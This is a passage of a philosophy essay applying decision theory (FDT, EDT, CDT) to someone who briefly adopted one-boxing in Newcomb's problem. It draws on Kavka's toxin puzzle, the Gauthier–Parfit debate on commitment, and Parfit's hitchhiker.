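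A late adopter has a further reason to go right, even if she judges by policies. Suppose she took up FDT recently, and her old procedure would have had her pay the $100. Let ε be the chance that the predictor modelled only her old self. With that chance, a policy of going left kills her, because the predictor foresaw the old choice and planted the bomb. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy is worth having only when

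ε × $10,000,000 < $100,

so ε has to be below one in 100,000. The tiny error rate in MacAskill's case doesn't protect her unless it holds for people who changed their procedure after the predictor examined them. With a snapshot from a random moment of forty years and an adoption period of one year, ε is 39/40.

Rejecting FDT's advice about the bomb doesn't commit her to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. While the box is opaque, she doesn't know how much she will get by one-boxing, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. It would apply if somebody opened the box and showed her that it was empty. She would then be like the person whose coin came up tails, and could justify leaving the thousand only by citing a policy that had already failed to get her any money.

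## Decide what to do if you adopted the procedure briefly and then dropped it

Suppose the forty-year-old became a one-boxer in March, changed her mind a month later, and now thinks she should take both boxes. It is autumn, the boxes are in front of her, and the predictor may have examined her in March. She has to decide whether to follow the procedure she held then or act on her present view.

| | Snapshot from March | Snapshot from any other time | Accurate forward predictor |
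|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps to it and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She abandons it and takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Only a snapshot predictor pays her both the million and the thousand for changing her mind, because it didn't account for April. A forward predictor may occasionally leave the million for a two-boxer by mistake, but she can't make that happen.

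If a snapshot predictor picked a random moment from her forty years, f is 1/480. With accurate readings, one-boxing is worth $2,083 on average and two-boxing $3,083. The earlier calculation, in which even 16 days could justify one-boxing, assumed that she still held the procedure the predictor had read, but she now uses a different one to choose.

Her choice could still be evidence about March. If she can't bring herself to take the thousand, perhaps her conversion was more sincere than she thought. Let d be the amount by which leaving the thousand raises the probability that a March reading was "one-box". On EDT she should leave it if f × d × M > K, so d has to exceed 0.48, which is a large change in her view of a month she can remember. If she knows that the examination took place in March, f is 1 and d only has to exceed 0.001. A slight doubt about her sincerity that month could then be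 enough reason to leave the thousand.

The chance that she faces a forward predictor probably matters more. As before, even a 1% chance of an accurate one justifies one-boxing on EDT, and on FDT too if the predictor worked out what the procedure she uses today would recommend.

### Planning to drop it

A person who is a sincere one-boxer during a snapshot and a two-boxer afterwards gets the highest payoff in the table, but an accurate predictor would notice a plan to switch. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein, 2003) describes a player tormented by the wish to be a one-boxer by temperament, so that the million is there, and then to have an unplanned change of temperament when she chooses.

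*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) shows why the plan fails. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

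A day's illness would be worth a million dollars, but Kavka's toxin puzzle offers you the money just for intending, at midnight, to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You can't get it by planning to form that intention and then change your mind after midnight, because somebody who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend to. Dropping the plan doesn't help either if you can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and will have no reason to make yourself ill.

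The contract forbids the usual ways around this problem. You may not arrange to forfeit your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink the toxin, hire a hitman to kill you if you don't, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. All you can do is grit your teeth at midnight and repeat that you will drink it. Kavka thinks this is useless because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. You have strong reasons to intend to drink the toxin but none to drink it, and you can't intend something at will any more than you can believe it at will.

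The billionaire's scanner is in effect a snapshot predictor, since it detects only your state at midnight and the billionaire pays on that basis, whatever happens later. Someone who honestly meant to drink and changed their mind the next morning would still be paid. The forty-year-old was like this in March, because she expected to remain a one-boxer. She could not easily do this again. She dropped the procedure when the dominance argument came to seem stronger, so she would now expect to drop it again, and that expectation would undermine any new conversion.

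A less accurate scanner makes pretence more profitable. Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a fallible lie detector, and cites estimates that current lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time. If the detector is right 75% of the time about both truthful and untruthful people, someone who falsely claims to have the intention collects $250,000 on average. Someone who has it collects $750,000 on average, which is still $500,000 more.

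### Gauthier's case for keeping to it

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. One will harvest next week and his neighbour a week later, and each would do better with the other's help. The neighbour will help him only if she believes he will help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he is indifferent to her, and he is a poor liar. If he always does whatever will be best for him from that moment on, he won't return her help. She knows this, so they both harvest alone.

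Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for a person's life, including the options it opens up. A farmer who honours his assurances can give a sincere one, and so gets help with his harvest. On this view an act can be rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better for the person at the time. Gauthier requires that making the commitment and keeping it leave you better off than making no commitment. The toxin case easily meets this condition, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

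Gauthier's argument about the toxin is addressed to people who would refuse to drink. Suppose you could be tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, you would surely agree for a million dollars. Gauthier says it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same money without the bad night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

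The forty-year-old made no promise, but we can treat her March resolution as a commitment and apply Gauthier's test. If the snapshot dates from March, keeping to the resolution gives her $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if she had never converted, so she should leave the thousand. If the snapshot dates from any other time, keeping to it leaves her with nothing, and she may drop it. If she doesn't know the date, keeping to it is worth an average of $2,083, so it passes the test, as it would for any conversion that lasted more than about 15 days. Gauthier allows people to change their minds with good reason, for example when their values change or the situation proves different from what they expected. Coming to accept the dominance argument doesn't seem to be such a reason.

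All this assumes that other people can tell what you are like. Gauthier's best-known book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argues, in the summary given by MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, and then rational to act on it. Its author also works out how readable people have to be for this to pay. Say that two people get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they don't, and that someone who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. Let r be the share of people who cooperate with those they take to be cooperators. Let p be the chance that two such people recognise each other, and q the chance that an exploiter fools one of them. Compared with a world where nobody cooperates, a cooperator gains rp on average and loses (1 − r)q, while an exploiter gains 2rq. Being a cooperator is better when

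rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, that is, when p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population are cooperators, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them, and more than eleven times as often if only a tenth are.

### Parfit and Lewis's case for dropping it

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like this, but denies that acting on it must then be rational. He traces three versions of Gauthier's view. The last column of the table applies each version to the forty-year-old, assuming a snapshot predictor examined her in March.

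| Version | Acting on a disposition is rational if | What it implies for her |
|---|---|---|
| A | you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | One box, if that was why she converted |
| B | you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | One box |
| C | you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | Both boxes |

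Parfit argues against A with a story about a desert island. You regularly threaten to set off a bomb unless I obey you. My only way to avoid becoming your slave is to become someone who ignores threats, which you will be able to see. I do, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. A implies that it is rational for me to refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this, then moved to B, which allows me to give up a disposition that has turned out badly. Parfit therefore adds that my disposition saved my life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition still made my life go better on balance, so B also implies that I should refuse and die.

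C avoids this result, but it implies that the farmer has no reason to return his neighbour's help. His trustworthiness was useful to him while they were making their agreement. Once she has helped him, he would be better off without it, if only for long enough to break his word. The forty-year-old's one-boxing disposition was useful in the same way while the snapshot was being taken.

Another of Parfit's cases involves a disposition that someone needs only briefly. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is also rational because it results from an advantageous disposition, which Parfit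 finds very hard to believe.

David Lewis took the same position on nuclear deterrence. According to Parfit, Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that we cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition. He treats the acts that follow from it as unwelcome side effects, which someone can accept for the sake of a good policy while still calling them irrational.

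Gauthier's best reply to Parfit and Lewis is that their views force a rational person to work around her own rationality. If she believes that drinking the toxin would be irrational, and that she will be rational tomorrow, she can't intend to drink it. To form that intention, she has to find a drug or talk herself into a false theory, while Gauthier's reasoner can form it by deciding to drink. He sees no reason to accept an account of rationality that defeats its own purpose when another is available.

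On the other side, Parfit argues that a belief about rationality can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only acts by people called Bertie in pink bow ties are rational, we would have reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. Gauthier accepts this example, but replies that beliefs can be judged by their truth, however we form them, whereas actions have no standard independent of good deliberation. He and Parfit disagree about whether actions have such a standard, so neither can settle the matter by assuming an answer.

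Parfit's argument seems stronger in the March case. The snapshot predictor has already filled the box, the forty-year-old changed her mind honestly, and on B she would give up $1,000 for a benefit she already has. She also no longer has the disposition to one-box, so she would have to do it against her own judgement. But Gauthier is right that she could hardly have got the million by accepting Parfit's view all along. If she had believed in March that one-boxing was irrational, an accurate snapshot would probably have shown it.

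### Binding yourself in advance

Parfit and Lewis's view is easier to accept if people can bind themselves, since they can then get the benefit without having to choose an irrational act later. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory along these lines. In their example, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. Reasoning piece by piece, she takes them all. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

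Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, extracts a general principle from this defence. If a theory has bad results only for people who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it. He rejects the principle because giving someone the power to bind herself gives her a different decision problem. It would be useful to be omniscient as well, but a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient still counts against it. The excuse would work if no rule could help people who are unable to bind themselves. Meacham describes one that does, called committal decision theory. It evaluates complete plans, which specify an act for every decision problem, using the beliefs and desires a person started with:

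value of a plan = sum over possible outcomes of (initial probability of the outcome, given the plan) × (initial value of the outcome)

You then do whatever the best plan says, even if you never committed to it. The initial probability can be causal or evidential. Meacham notes that binding doesn't help a causal reasoner if the predictor made its forecast before she was born.

On the evidential version, the forty-year-old should probably one-box whether she held the procedure for a month or for forty years, since the plan to one-box looked best at the start. But she didn't follow that plan for most of her life, and she has now abandoned it. Meacham concedes a similar problem. Under his rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys even if she believes she will drink there, because the best plan is to go and not drink. The rule ranks plans on the assumption that the person will keep to them,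 so it is a poor guide for someone who kept to hers for a month.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal reasoners should one-box, even without any special way to bind themselves. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was self-pitying. He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. In the toxin puzzle, if you decide before midnight to drink the toxin, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. A causal reasoner can then count the million among the effects of deciding. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an early decision to one-box can cause both the prediction and the act.

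Spohn has to explain how you could have decided before you had heard of the problem. He suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when you deliberate. Similarly, you have long had a fixed view about whether there are polar bears in Africa, though you may never have considered the question. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

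The forty-year-old has since reversed the decision that could have influenced a March snapshot, so that decision does not cause what she does today, and Spohn's argument gives her no reason to one-box. His argument may also imply that she had less to gain from the March snapshot than she thinks. In Spohn's strong sense, someone who has decided won't even consider the possibility of changing her mind. A convert who was open to the arguments she met in April had not decided in that sense. If the predictor was looking for that kind of decision, it would have left the box empty.

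In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves to one-box in case we ever meet a predictor. He says a bound person who took one box would be blindly executing a plan, not making a rational decision. He also doubts that binding yourself pays in general, since you might meet a predictor that rewards two-boxers, like the rival considered earlier. In his version, Newcomb's Revenge, everyone takes both boxes, but people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. If such a predictor took its snapshot in March, the forty-year-old's brief conversion cost her a million dollars.

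A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that such predictors are rare, whereas people often decide whether to trust us based on what they think of our character. That seems right about daily life, but Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another. If they do, they may have reason to keep their commitments without any special theory of rational choice.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

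A very short examination can determine everything you stand to gain. In a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert when a driver stops. He cares only about money and is very good at reading faces. He will take you to the city if he expects you to pay him $10,000 there. Your cash is in the city, so you can't pay him now, and once you arrive you will have no selfish reason to pay.

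Suppose he looks at you for ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. If you honestly intend to pay, you have a 95% chance of being rescued, and if you don't, a 5% chance. It makes no difference whether you have been a person of your word for forty years or became one when you saw his car. Ten seconds is less than a hundred-millionth of forty years, but f is 1 if you have the intention while he looks. So even a brief adoption can be long enough, whatever the stakes, if it covers the examination.

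In the city, you know you are safe. CDT recommends keeping the money, and so does EDT, since refusing to pay is no longer evidence that the driver left you in the desert. FDT recommends paying if the driver worked out what your procedure would recommend at the cash machine. Its defenders say that if he reasoned correctly, you cannot be in the city and refuse, because he would have left you in the desert.

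This defence doesn't cover a driver who read only your intention at the time. Suppose you fully meant to pay, but on the way a fellow passenger persuaded you that paying would be irrational. The driver read your intention correctly and didn't try to predict the conversation. You can therefore be in the city and refuse to pay without contradiction, just as the forty-year-old can find the million and take the thousand as well. You may still owe him the money because you promised it, but that is a moral reason and doesn't depend on how he read you.

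### Past readings and future examinations

One reason a person might act on a procedure she has dropped is that a past forecast depended on what she would choose now. This is plausible if the forecast came from a forward predictor, but not if it came from a snapshot taken in a month when she reasoned differently.

The other is that someone may examine her in future, which can matter even to a causal reasoner. Parfit allows that Gauthier's argument may work when a person has to keep an old agreement while negotiating a new one. If the farmer were not leaving for Florida, he would have a good reason to return the help, because his neighbours would be deciding whether to help him next year.

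If no later predictor is watching, the forty-year-old can take both boxes this morning and become a one-boxer again this afternoon, in time for the next predictor. A snapshot predictor might pay her for this if the new conversion were sincere. But her record now shows that she adopted the procedure in March and dropped it in April, so both she and any predictor that consults the record have reason to expect her to drop it again. Unless something has changed since April that makes her believe she will keep to it this time, she is in the same position as the person who plans to intend to drink the toxin.
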